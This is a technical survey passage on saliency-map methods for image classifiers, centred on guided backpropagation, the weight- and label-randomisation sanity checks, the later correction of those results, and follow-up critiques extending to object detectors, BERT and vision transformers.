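At a low percentile, RectGrad's threshold is negative, so even the inactive unit's signal of 1,000 passes through. At the 50th percentile, the inactive unit makes the threshold 0, and RectGrad becomes the guided backpropagation rule. In a layer with many inactive units, a wide range of percentiles would give a threshold of 0.

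This fits what Kim and colleagues saw when they varied $q$ for ImageNet photographs of cabbage butterflies, using the Inception V4 network. At $q = 0$ the maps were incomprehensible. They improved rapidly up to $q = 20$, then didn't change significantly up to $q = 80$. Between 80 and 90, the maps highlighted the butterfly and some flowers or grass. Above 95, mainly the spots on its wings remained.

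Kim and colleagues suspected that most activations were zero, which would keep the threshold near zero from the 20th to the 80th percentile and make all these maps resemble guided backpropagation multiplied by the input. This explanation is plausible and would also account for the poor maps at $q = 0$, where the threshold is the lowest score in the layer and inactive units pass on their signals. But they did not report the share of zeros in each layer, and they judged the maps by eye.

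If Kim and colleagues are right, guided backpropagation is insensitive to percentiles in a limited sense. Adding a threshold on importance scores to its backward pass would change almost nothing over a wide range of percentiles, because the guided rule already blocks every unit that the threshold would block. This insensitivity comes from inactive units in hidden layers, so it is little guide to how many zeros the finished map contains. It also ends around the 80th percentile, well below the 98th that they used for their main comparisons.

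Kim and colleagues also masked finished guided maps at the 95th percentile, to make them about as sparse as the RectGrad maps. The masked guided maps still highlighted parts of the background. In a network trained on images with a patch of random values in one corner, they still gave the patch a non-trivial share of their scores.

Masking may fail because noise grows as the signal is propagated back to the pixels. Suppose a relevant feature has a signal of 10 in an upper layer and an irrelevant feature has a signal of 1. If the lower layers multiply the relevant signal by 1 and the irrelevant signal by 20, the final scores are 10 and 20. A mask on the finished map with a cutoff between those scores would keep the irrelevant feature and drop the relevant one. A threshold in the upper layer could have removed the irrelevant signal before it grew.

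Cleaner maps are not necessarily more specific to a class. Kim and colleagues found that RectGrad maps changed clearly when an adversarial image changed the network's answer, and concluded that the method was at least as class sensitive as the others they tested. Khakzar and colleagues found that the correlation between maps for different classes was as high for RectGrad as for guided backpropagation. This is stronger evidence because it covers many photographs.

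### What stable maps can hide

Even if guided maps were completely unaffected by percentile operations, this would not show whether they depend on the model. Let $M_A$ and $M_B$ be the maps of two networks for the same image, and let $f$ be any fixed sequence of processing steps. Then

$$M_A = M_B \quad \Rightarrow \quad f(M_A) = f(M_B)$$

A percentile threshold is computed from each map's own values, so two identical maps have identical thresholds. If a trained network and a random one give the same guided backpropagation map, the two maps will still be identical after clipping or thresholding at the same percentile, whichever percentile is chosen.

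A map that is stable under percentile thresholding may or may not be faithful to the model. Suppose a linear classifier uses four of ten pixels, each with a weight of 1. Its plain gradient is 1 at those pixels and 0 elsewhere, and every mask up to the 60th percentile leaves it unchanged. An edge detector that doesn't use the classifier at all could mark the same four pixels and be just as stable. Sparsity doesn't establish faithfulness either. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of 11 explanation methods on eight networks, reports a sparsity score for each method but treats it as a description of the maps, not a ranking of their quality.

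The converse of the implication above is false, because processing can make different maps identical. For example, the scores 1, 2, 4, 9 and 1, 2, 9, 4 have their maximum at different pixels, but capping them at 2 turns both into 1, 2, 2, 2. Masks that record only which pixels were selected remove even more information, since they discard all differences in strength among those pixels.

Rescaling each map by its own range hides differences in overall strength between networks, just as it does between classes. Sundararajan and Taly show this with integrated gradients, whose scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the image and for a reference image. When they replaced a digit classifier's weights with random ones, this sum fell towards zero. The pictures did not show the drop because the software stretched every map to the full range from black to white.

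Numerical scores that use only the order of the pixels can also fail to reflect changes in the map. Huang and Liu showed this with Guided AbsoluteGrad, which despite its name is not a form of guided backpropagation. It averages the absolute gradients of several noisy copies of an image and scales down the pixels whose gradients vary less than a chosen percentile. They raised that percentile from the 15th to the 85th on 3,976 ImageNet photographs. The insertion score, which tracks the network's confidence as pixels are restored from the highest-ranked down, barely changed, from 0.684 to 0.682. Their own measure, which also counts how much of the map's total lies in the top pixels, rose from 0.309 to 0.438.

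Using a common scale for all maps avoids part of this problem. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) notes that scaling each map separately can make an image full of a feature look like an image with almost none of it. It sets the scale from the scores of a large collection of images, so a map can be entirely bright or entirely dark. A shared threshold would also help when comparing two networks. Computing it from the trained network's map and applying it to both maps would preserve a difference in strength that separate percentiles remove.

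## What happens to the maps when weights or labels are randomised

A guided map that hardly depends on the class it is supposed to explain may also hardly depend on what the network has learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues at Google Brain tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by checking whether saliency maps changed when they replaced trained networks' weights with random numbers or trained other networks on shuffled labels. In 2018 they reported that guided maps did not change at all when the weights were randomised. They later corrected this result, which a software bug had exaggerated, but an important part of the finding held.

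### The reasoning behind the tests

Someone debugging a network needs a map that depends on the network as well as the image. If a working network and a broken one produce the same map, the map cannot show which one is broken.

The parameter randomisation test replaces all of a network's weights with random numbers, which erases everything the network has learned. For a linear model, the plain gradient would change completely, since it consists of the weights.

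The label randomisation test compares the saliency maps of a network trained on the true labels with those of one trained on shuffled labels. Shuffling destroys the relationship between the images and their labels, so the second network can only memorise. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the maps were the same for both networks, they could not explain how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

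Every explanation method produces the same maps under some changes to the model or data. This rules out a method only for tasks where those changes matter. For example, a map that does not depend on the weights might still reflect the network's architecture, which can be useful on its own, since even untrained convolutional networks can remove noise from a picture. Adebayo and colleagues would accept such a map only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough.

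As with class sensitivity, passing these tests proves little, because fresh random noise would pass both. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore calls them necessary but not sufficient. Failure can also be harder to interpret than it looks, since *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight test depend on the image data.

### Networks, procedures and measures

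The largest network in the main experiments was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet. The correct class was among its five highest-scoring classes for 93.9% of test images. Adebayo and colleagues also trained two small networks on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. One had two convolutional layers and reached 99.2% accuracy on the MNIST digits, and the other had only fully connected layers and reached 98.7%.

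"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised the weights in two ways. One of them, cascading randomisation, started with the layer that produces the logits and moved down towards the pixels, leaving each layer random along the way. For Inception v3 this took 17 steps, covering the logits, then 11 blocks of several filters each, then five ordinary convolutional layers. Each step also replaced the layer's biases and normalisation values, so nothing the network had learned remained after the last step.

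Cascading randomisation cannot isolate the effect of a lower layer, because all the layers above it are already random. Adebayo and colleagues therefore also randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights everywhere else. They drew the random weights from a truncated normal distribution, and got the same results with a uniform distribution.

They compared the maps before and after randomisation using Spearman rank correlation, with and without absolute values. For ImageNet they added SSIM and a measure based on histograms of gradients, where "gradients" means changes in brightness across the map. This measure divides each map into cells of 16 × 16 pixels, records the directions of the brightness changes in each cell, and correlates the results. They scaled each map to between −1 and 1 for display.

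They also checked what scores unrelated maps would get. For 50 ImageNet photographs, they compared the plain gradient map with an array of random numbers, and the average score was within 0.002 of zero on all four measures. Two random arrays also scored close to zero, with a maximum of 0.078 on the histogram measure. A high score therefore indicates that two maps are similar. However, the similarity may come from the photograph rather than the networks, and a comparison with noise cannot detect this.

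### Results with random weights

The plain gradient changed clearly under cascading randomisation. Randomising the logit layer alone should be enough to change it, because the new weights combine the derivatives below them in a way unrelated to the trained weights. A guided map should barely change in that case if Nie and colleagues are right that every unit contributes much the same filtered copy of the image.

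Grad-CAM maps also changed, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* lists the plain gradient and Grad-CAM as the methods that passed. But the result for Grad-CAM depends on the measure, because its SSIM scores stayed as high as those of guided backpropagation. A likely reason is that Grad-CAM maps are coarse. SSIM used windows only 5 pixels wide, and an enlarged Grad-CAM map is almost flat within such a window, so there is little pattern to compare.

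Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the weight-randomisation test. In the original version of their paper, Adebayo and colleagues reported that neither map changed at any stage of the cascade, for any network or dataset. They also reported that randomising any single layer left both maps almost the same.

In a medical example, they used an Inception v4 network that estimates a child's age in months from a bone X-ray. They compared its guided map with one from the same architecture with completely random weights, and described the two as virtually indistinguishable. A doctor who saw only the map would not have known that the second network was untrained.

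### The correction

The claim that guided maps do not change at all was wrong. Sixt and colleagues got different guided maps when they repeated the test, and confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the guided and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical even after the randomisation reached the early layers.

Before *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* was published, a peer reviewer noticed that its Guided Grad-CAM pictures looked the same as the guided backpropagation pictures, pixel for pixel. Guided Grad-CAM should be the product of the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps, but in one picture it was nonzero in the top left corner, where Grad-CAM was zero. This may or may not have been the same bug.

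Adebayo and colleagues published an erratum with the code for *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and updated the paper. According to the erratum, guided maps are still invariant to the weights of the higher layers, but randomising the lower layers distorts them. The map of a completely random network still closely resembles the input image. They conclude that their overall findings are unchanged.

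This claim is right about the higher layers, and Sixt and colleagues also found that the guided map for VGG-16 did not change when they randomised the last layer. That layer turns the network's features into class scores, so a map that does not depend on it cannot fully explain why the network scored one class above another.

But the erratum also replaces the claim that a random network's map matches the trained network's map with the claim that the random network's map resembles the photograph. Two maps can both resemble a photograph and still differ from each other. In Nie and colleagues' experiments with partly random networks, the maps did differ, because trained convolutional layers removed much of the background and random ones did not. A guided map might therefore reveal a fault in the early filters, but not one in the top layers.

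The bone X-ray comparison comes from the version before the correction, so the bug may have made those two maps look more alike than they were. Even after the correction, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of the field, still makes the stronger claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model's parameters and training data.

### Methods that multiply by the image

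The results were less clear for two methods that multiply derivatives by the input image. Gradient-times-input multiplies the derivative at each pixel by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradients on the way from a reference image $\bar{x}$ to the image $x$, has the formula

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}\Big|_{\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x})}\, d\alpha$$

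Averaging helps with saturation. In the earlier example of a unit whose output stops rising once its two inputs add up to 1, the plain gradient is zero when both inputs are 1. But on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the derivatives are 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so integrated gradients gives each input a score of 0.5. The scores add up to 1, which is the change in the output.

For a linear model with weights $w$, an input image $x$ and a black reference, gradient × input and integrated gradients both give $w \odot x$. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* derives half this value for integrated gradients, but then the scores would not add up to the change in output between the reference and the image. With random weights, this product is a noisy version of the image, whereas the gradient alone is pure noise.

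Inception v3 showed a similar pattern. Adebayo and colleagues made both kinds of map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, and its shape was still visible after they had randomised several blocks. The maps also remained similar to the originals as measured by rank correlation with absolute values, SSIM and the histogram measure. Without absolute values, though, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

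A toy image with four pixels shows how both results can be true. The gradients before and after randomisation are unrelated, but the pixel values stay the same:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Gradient, trained weights | −0.9 | 1.1 | −0.8 | 0.7 |
| Gradient times input, trained weights | −0.9 | 2.2 | −4 | 7 |
| Gradient, random weights | 1.2 | 0.8 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
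| Gradient times input, random weights | 1.2 | 1.6 | −5.5 | −9 |

Both products rank the pixels in the same order as the image does when absolute values are used, so their rank correlation is 1. When the signs are kept, the correlation is −0.2. The image determines which pixels have large scores, and the network determines their signs.

Adebayo and colleagues tested this explanation without a network. They multiplied ImageNet photographs by each of two unrelated arrays of random numbers and compared the products. The photograph dominated the product even when the random array changed drastically. They concluded that methods of this type could mostly return the input when the gradients are noisy.

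Black pixels make the effect stronger because their product with the gradient is always zero, and shared zeros raise the rank correlation between absolute values. MNIST digits are mostly black, so a high correlation between absolute values means very little there. One peer reviewer saw this special treatment of black as the main reason to avoid these methods, since in natural photographs there is no more reason to treat black as "nothing" than grey or white.

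*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found the same drop for integrated gradients on an Inception network. The rank correlation fell close to zero once the last layer was randomised and stayed there for the rest of the cascade.

Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input therefore do depend on the upper layers, but displaying absolute values hides much of this dependence. Guided backpropagation fails differently, because the upper layers make almost no difference to the map itself. Gupta and Arora (2019) proposed computing a map for every class and making the classes compete for each pixel, to help existing methods pass the tests.

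### Results with shuffled labels

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues randomly permuted the training labels of MNIST and Fashion MNIST and trained both small networks until they predicted the permuted labels for more than 95% of the training images. On new images, the networks did no better than guessing. The researchers then made maps for the same test images with these networks and with networks trained on the true labels.

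The plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. Grad-CAM maps broke up into disconnected patches. For integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, many scores changed sign, but the shape of the digit or piece of clothing remained clearly visible. Fashion MNIST pictures have fewer black pixels than the digits, so black backgrounds cannot fully explain why the shape remained visible.

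The guided backpropagation maps also changed visibly. This is consistent with the erratum, because training on shuffled labels can change a network's early filters as well as its upper layers. However, the new maps still looked plausible. For an image of a zero, the guided map from the network trained on shuffled labels still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Someone who saw only this map could easily believe that the network had learned to recognise zeros.

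It is less clear that a faithful map should have looked different. A network that memorises digits still has to tell the images apart, and it can only do so by their strokes, since the background is the same in all of them. One peer reviewer similarly suggested that the features useful for classifying an image may also be useful for memorising it, but still expected to see some difference.

The label test is therefore weaker evidence against guided backpropagation than the weight test. It also covers only small networks and simple images, because Adebayo and colleagues did not train an ImageNet network on shuffled labels. It still shows that a sensible-looking guided map is not evidence that a network has learned anything useful.

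### Comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector is a program that marks where the brightness of an image changes sharply. It uses no training data and no classifier. Adebayo and colleagues ran one on photographs of a junco, corn and a wheaten terrier, and compared its output with saliency maps from Inception v3. The guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps most resembled the detected edges.

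Edges can also fall on the parts of a photograph that a person would expect to matter, such as the outline of a bird. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this invites confirmation bias, because people who see the outline may take it as the reason for the classification.

They also blacked out everything in a photograph except the edges. The guided maps for this version looked much like those for the original, which suggests that the rest of the photograph contributes little to the maps.

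However, a map's similarity to an edge detector's output is weak evidence on its own. Neural networks use edges too, so if a network recognised a bird by its outline, a faithful map would show that outline. One peer reviewer of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* found the maps only somewhat similar to detected edges and pointed out that the differences could reflect the model. The randomisation tests are more informative because they change the network and keep the photograph the same.

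### Why edges appear with a single filter

To explain the edges, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a very small network. It slides one 3 × 3 filter $w$ over a greyscale image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the ReLU at position $(i, j)$ is open and 0 if it is closed. The output and its derivative with respect to a pixel away from the border are

$$\ell(x) = \sum_{i,j} \text{ReLU}\big((w * x)_{ij}\big), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{p,q=-1}^{1} w_{pq}\, a_{i-p,\,j-q}$$

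Here $w_{00}$ is the weight at the centre of the filter. The derivative depends on the image only through the nine ReLUs around the pixel. Each is open or closed, so the derivative has at most $2^9 = 512$ values. In an area of uniform brightness, all nine are in the same state, so every pixel there has the same derivative. Near an edge, some can be open and others closed, which gives a different value and makes the edge visible.

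The same thing happens in a single row of pixels. Suppose the filter multiplies the left neighbour by −2, the pixel itself by 1 and the right neighbour by 2, and the row continues at the same brightness beyond both ends:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter response | 5 | 5 | 5 | −3 | −7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
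| ReLU | open | open | open | closed | closed | open | open | open |
| Derivative | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The derivative is 1 in both the bright and dark areas, although their brightness differs by a factor of five. Only the four pixels around the edge stand out.

However, this filter misses an edge where the row goes from dark to bright, because all the responses are then positive, so every ReLU is open and the derivative is 1 everywhere. One peer reviewer was not convinced by the general argument and noted that the published pictures did not strictly imitate an edge detector. Another pointed out that a network with one convolutional layer is itself much like an edge detector, so a map full of edges might describe it correctly.

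The network in this single-filter analysis adds up its ReLU outputs, so the backward signal reaching every ReLU is 1. Guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only in blocking negative backward signals, so here the two methods give the same map. The analysis can explain why edges appear in either map, but not why a deep random network gives a recognisable picture with guided backpropagation and noise with the plain gradient. That difference arises only when some backward signals are negative. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that a similar principle may apply to stacked convolutional layers, but they do not prove it.

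## What a failed randomisation test proves

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* concludes that methods that fail its tests are unsuitable for debugging a model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a 2023 textbook, similarly calls sensitivity to the weights the bare minimum for any explanation method. Critics generally accept this principle but dispute whether similar maps before and after randomisation prove that a method ignores the weights, since two networks can rely on the same pixels and noise can change a similarity score.

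### When both networks respond to the same object

An MNIST picture contains only a white digit on a black background. A trained network has to use the digit, and a random convolutional network may respond to it too, because the rest of the picture is empty. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argue that accurate saliency maps of the two networks could therefore look alike without the method being flawed. They suspect a milder version of the problem in ImageNet, where many photographs show a single centred object.

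They express the argument as a causal diagram with four variables. $T$ is the task, meaning a distribution of images and labels, $X$ is the image, $M$ is the choice between a trained and a random model, and $S$ is the saliency map. The arrows run from causes to effects:

$$T \to M \to S, \qquad T \to X \to S$$

The task affects both what the trained model learns and which images people test it on. The model and the map are therefore also connected through the task and the image, along the route $M \leftarrow T \to X \to S$. Such a route is a back-door path, which can make two variables appear related even if neither affects the other. Yona and Greenfeld deal with it by comparing the two models within each task and then averaging over the tasks:

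$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $M_t$ is the network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is the random network. The original test is the special case that includes only ordinary tasks, such as recognising digits.

The diagram doesn't fully support the claim that the original test is confounded. The back-door path runs through the image, and the original test already blocks that path by giving both networks the same image. The task is better understood as changing the size of the model's effect on the map. The practical point still holds, because a small effect on one task does not imply a small effect on all tasks.

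To test this, they deleted the bottom half of each MNIST digit with probability 1/2 and trained a network to detect the deletion. For intact digits, this network's guided map clearly differed from a random network's. The ordinary task never deletes anything, so if the two tasks are equally likely, an intact digit has a 2/3 probability of coming from the ordinary task and a 1/3 probability of coming from the new one. Even if the maps did not differ on the ordinary task, the average difference for intact digits would therefore be a third of the difference on the new task.

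Two further experiments used pictures with more than one object. In the first, Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise which shape, if any, had been added, both to 99% accuracy. The guided map highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second.

In the other experiment, each image combined two small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, in random positions. The classes were split into two groups, and only the picture from the first group determined the label. After fine-tuning on these pairs, a ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy, and its guided map highlighted only the espresso. The maps from a random ResNet-18 and from the pretrained network before fine-tuning highlighted both pictures. The plain gradient gave similar results in both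 experiments.

These experiments are more informative than the half-digit task because their design determines which object a good map should highlight. They show that guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned. However, the evidence consists of example pictures without similarity scores. It is also unclear which layers changed the map, because training can change every layer. Under Nie and colleagues' theory, the baboon would also disappear from the guided map if the convolutional filters had learned to ignore baboons.

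Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation, and that it may be too weak to distinguish between most methods. But their version of the test is easier to pass, because different maps on a single task can make the average nonzero. Someone debugging a digit classifier needs the map to change for that classifier, not for one that detects missing halves.

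### What top-down randomisation leaves intact

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from two tests that gave conflicting results for guided backpropagation. They used 1,000 ImageNet images and several classifiers, including ResNet-50. When they randomised the networks from the top down, guided backpropagation did worse than the plain gradient, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients. But when they blurred the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image and tracked the network's output, it did much better than all three.

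Part of their explanation is that top-down randomisation leaves the lower layers intact at first. If the trained lower layers do not respond to a pixel, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it. A faithful map should therefore leave that pixel dark both before and after randomisation. They illustrated this by randomising the layers above the twelfth in a VGG-16. The LRP maps still highlighted facial features, a hat and the outline of a fish, but not grass or the surface of a lake.

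Large activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose that every activation in one group is at least $K$ times as large as every activation in another, and that new Gaussian weights with mean zero connect both groups to the next unit. The groups have $n_L$ and $n_S$ members. If the contribution of the large group is positive, the probability that the small group contributes at least as much is no higher than

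$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

With 10 large activations, 40 small ones and $K = 10$, this is about 6%. The same parts of the image will therefore probably dominate the unit's input, even though its new weights are meaningless.

Skip connections preserve even more of the signal, because they let much of it bypass a randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised a convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the new logits still correlated with the old ones. The LRP map also barely changed, as a faithful map should if the network's output has hardly changed.

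Dropping the signs of the scores makes the maps from before and after randomisation look more similar, as it did for gradient-times-input. Large activations tend to receive large scores in both maps, but the new weights can change whether those activations count for or against the class. Binder and colleagues therefore argue for comparing signed scores.

Their argument only partly covers guided backpropagation. They prove that larger contributions lead to larger scores for gradient-times-input, for a form of LRP, and for Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over combinations of the other features. All three methods use the size of the activations. The guided rule uses only whether each ReLU was open, so it treats activations of 10 and 0.1 alike. Their point about pixels that the lower layers ignore does apply to guided backpropagation, and it fits Nie and colleagues' finding that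 trained convolutional layers remove the background from guided maps even when the later layers are random.

An intact forward signal does not justify every similarity between the maps from the trained and randomised networks. Randomising the logit layer leaves all the features below it unchanged, but it changes which of them count for or against each class. A map that stays the same at this step does not reflect that change. After every layer has been randomised, there is no trained forward signal, so any remaining similarity must come from the image, the architecture or the saliency method.

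### How noise affects the scores

The other part of the explanation concerns the similarity measures. In each window, SSIM multiplies a term for average brightness by

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a constant. Binder and colleagues prove that, if the covariance cannot be negative, the expected score is lowest when the covariance is zero, as it is for unrelated noise.

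For example, suppose two maps share a pattern with variance 1, and each also has its own noise with variance $n$. Ignoring $C$, the term equals $1/(1+n)$. It falls from 1 without noise to 0.5 at $n = 1$ and 0.1 at $n = 9$, although the shared pattern does not change. A noisy method can therefore appear very sensitive to the weights. Binder and colleagues show that rank correlation and mean squared difference have the same weakness.

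The same network and image always produce the same plain gradient, so if the speckle for one image changes between two networks, the weights must have caused it. But a low similarity score cannot show whether people can learn anything useful about the network from that change. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation affects a map, but reject it as a way to rank methods that pass.

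*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed two revised tests to address these problems. One of them, the smooth version, averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image before comparing networks. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber et al., 2024) applied the smooth version to VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with 50 copies per image, randomising the layers from the bottom up.

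Averaging strongly increased the SSIM scores of the plain gradient and SmoothGrad but barely affected those of guided backpropagation. This supports the claim that noise had lowered the scores of the first two methods. However, the largest gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18. Using more than 50 copies made little further difference, so noise of this kind seems to explain only a small part of the gap.

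The efficient version does not compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's scores into bins and calculates the entropy of the resulting histogram, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins. With $p_i$ as the share of scores in bin $i$, the entropy and the test score are

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad q = \frac{H_{\text{random}} - H_{\text{trained}}}{H_{\text{trained}}}$$

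The reasoning is that a completely random network should give a less orderly map. For example, if a trained network's scores fall into four bins with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. Shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 for the random network would raise the entropy by 42%, to 1.33.

By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original result. This is weak evidence that its maps are more faithful. A histogram ignores the position of each score, so moving all the highlighted pixels elsewhere would not change the entropy. If a plain gradient map already looks noisy for the trained network, its entropy also has less room to increase. In some settings, random scores not produced by any network ranked above SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or a version of LRP by small margins.

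Hedström and colleagues also checked how reliable the tests were by disturbing images and weights slightly or severely and seeing whether the results changed appropriately. The original and revised tests scored between 0.52 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect, and the revised ones generally did better. Every saliency method changed to some extent under randomisation, so all of them passed the yes-or-no check.

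Neither revised test, though, can show the most serious finding about guided backpropagation, which is that its maps stay the same when only the top layers are randomised. The efficient version randomises all layers at once. The bottom-up version starts with the early filters, on which guided maps clearly depend, so the map has already changed by the time the top layers are randomised.

### A replication that found different maps

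*What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues, 2019) failed to reproduce the original claim that guided maps do not depend on the weights. The paper used guided backpropagation to compare ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from deliberately altered images so that similar images are less likely to fool them. This comparison would have been pointless if the maps had not depended on the weights.

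They made maps for ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 with random weights, ordinary training and adversarial training. The guided maps for the three kinds of network looked very different. Their procedure differed from the original one in several ways:

| | *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* | Itazuri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main networks | Inception v3 and small networks | ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 |
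| Random weights | Layer by layer, down to the whole network | Whole network only |
| Display | Scores scaled to between −1 and 1 | Raw gradients in colour |
| Comparison | By eye and with similarity measures | By eye |

The software bug in the original test probably explains most of the conflict. Itazuri and colleagues never randomised the top layers alone, so their results don't contradict the corrected claim that guided maps are invariant to those layers. The colour display may also have made differences easier to see, but they did not test this.

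Itazuri and colleagues' comparison of two trained networks is more informative than the one with a random network. The guided maps for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 left out fine texture, such as a dog's hair and the detail in an insect's wing. This suggested that the network relied less on texture, which they tested by replacing the textures in ImageNet photographs. The adversarially trained network was less accurate than the ordinary one on the normal photographs (71.5% against 75.8%) but more accurate on the altered ones (11.1% against 6.9%).

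So guided maps can indicate a real difference between trained networks. This difference probably arises at least partly in the early filters, because the adversarially trained network's first layer had smaller weights, which made it less sensitive to faint edges and textures.

Itazuri and colleagues also argued that recognisable maps from random networks reflect the strengths of convolution, not a defect in the method. They cited an experiment in which AlexNet reached 12% accuracy on ImageNet with random convolutional layers and trained fully connected ones, when guessing would give about 0.1%. Random filters do preserve useful information, but the plain gradient of a random network is still noise, so the recognisable picture must also depend on the backward rule. Itazuri and colleagues sensibly recommend comparing guided maps with a baseline from another network instead of judging them alone.

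### Object detectors, text and vision transformers

Results also vary with the type of model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested three networks that draw boxes around objects and name them. They randomised the weights from the last layers down and judged the maps on six visible features, such as whether the randomised network's map traced edges or changed texture. Each feature added or subtracted a point, and a method that did well on at least one got an extra point. Higher scores, up to a maximum of 7, meant greater sensitivity to the weights.

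| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the results depend more on the detector than on the saliency method. Guided backpropagation's top score is misleading because EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so the method behaved like the plain gradient. For SSD, its maps traced edges after randomisation, which is largely consistent with the original criticism.

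The low score for Faster R-CNN is partly due to a checkerboard pattern in the guided maps of the random network. The pattern also raised the SSIM score, even though it shifted across the image. A high SSIM score can therefore come from an artefact that has little to do with the objects in the picture. The study used only 15 images for this test, so its scores are rough.

Padmanabhan and colleagues trained two SSD detectors on sonar images of marine debris, one with correct labels and one with random labels and inaccurate bounding boxes. The detectors' guided backpropagation maps differed, but for some objects only in strength and texture, so they suggest testing each class separately.

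For text, the closest evidence concerns integrated gradients. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews, then randomised its layers starting from the top. The maps changed immediately, and their median cosine similarity to the originals was close to zero, whether or not they were multiplied by the input. On images, multiplying by the input roughly doubled the SSIM score of the randomised network's maps.

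The difference probably comes from how the method scores words. BERT represents each word, or part of one, as a long list of numbers, and the software adds up the scores for those numbers. Positive and negative scores partly cancel, and the list has no visible outlines as an image does. The result shows that a failure on images need not carry over to text, but it is not evidence in favour of guided backpropagation, which the text experiments did not include.

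Most vision transformers have few or no ReLUs, so recent studies of them are more informative about the test than about guided backpropagation. Results from convolutional networks also may not apply to transformers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* found, for example, that methods related to Grad-CAM located objects well on convolutional networks and most transformers but poorly on transformers with linear attention, which needs less computation to combine information from different parts of an image.

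*qZACH-ViT* (2026), which introduces a transformer with a built-in explanation map, shows how much the choice of measure matters. It compared maps before and after complete randomisation, using cosine similarity, rank correlation and the overlap between their top 10% of scores. Unrelated maps would overlap by about 0.10.

| Map | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Top 10% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
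| Built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

The built-in map hardly changed according to cosine similarity, but it became unrelated to the original according to the other two measures. This can happen when all the scores are close together. For example, the maps (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 but a rank correlation of −1. The choice of measure also changes which method looks more sensitive, since integrated gradients has the lower cosine similarity but the higher overlap.

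*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found a smaller disagreement for a transformer designed to show each image patch's contribution. Its maps changed greatly under complete randomisation, but when the last layer was randomised, rank correlation fell faster than ordinary correlation. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* replaces the weights in ten randomly chosen layers instead of working from the top down. This reduces the influence of the order, but the result then depends on which layers are chosen.

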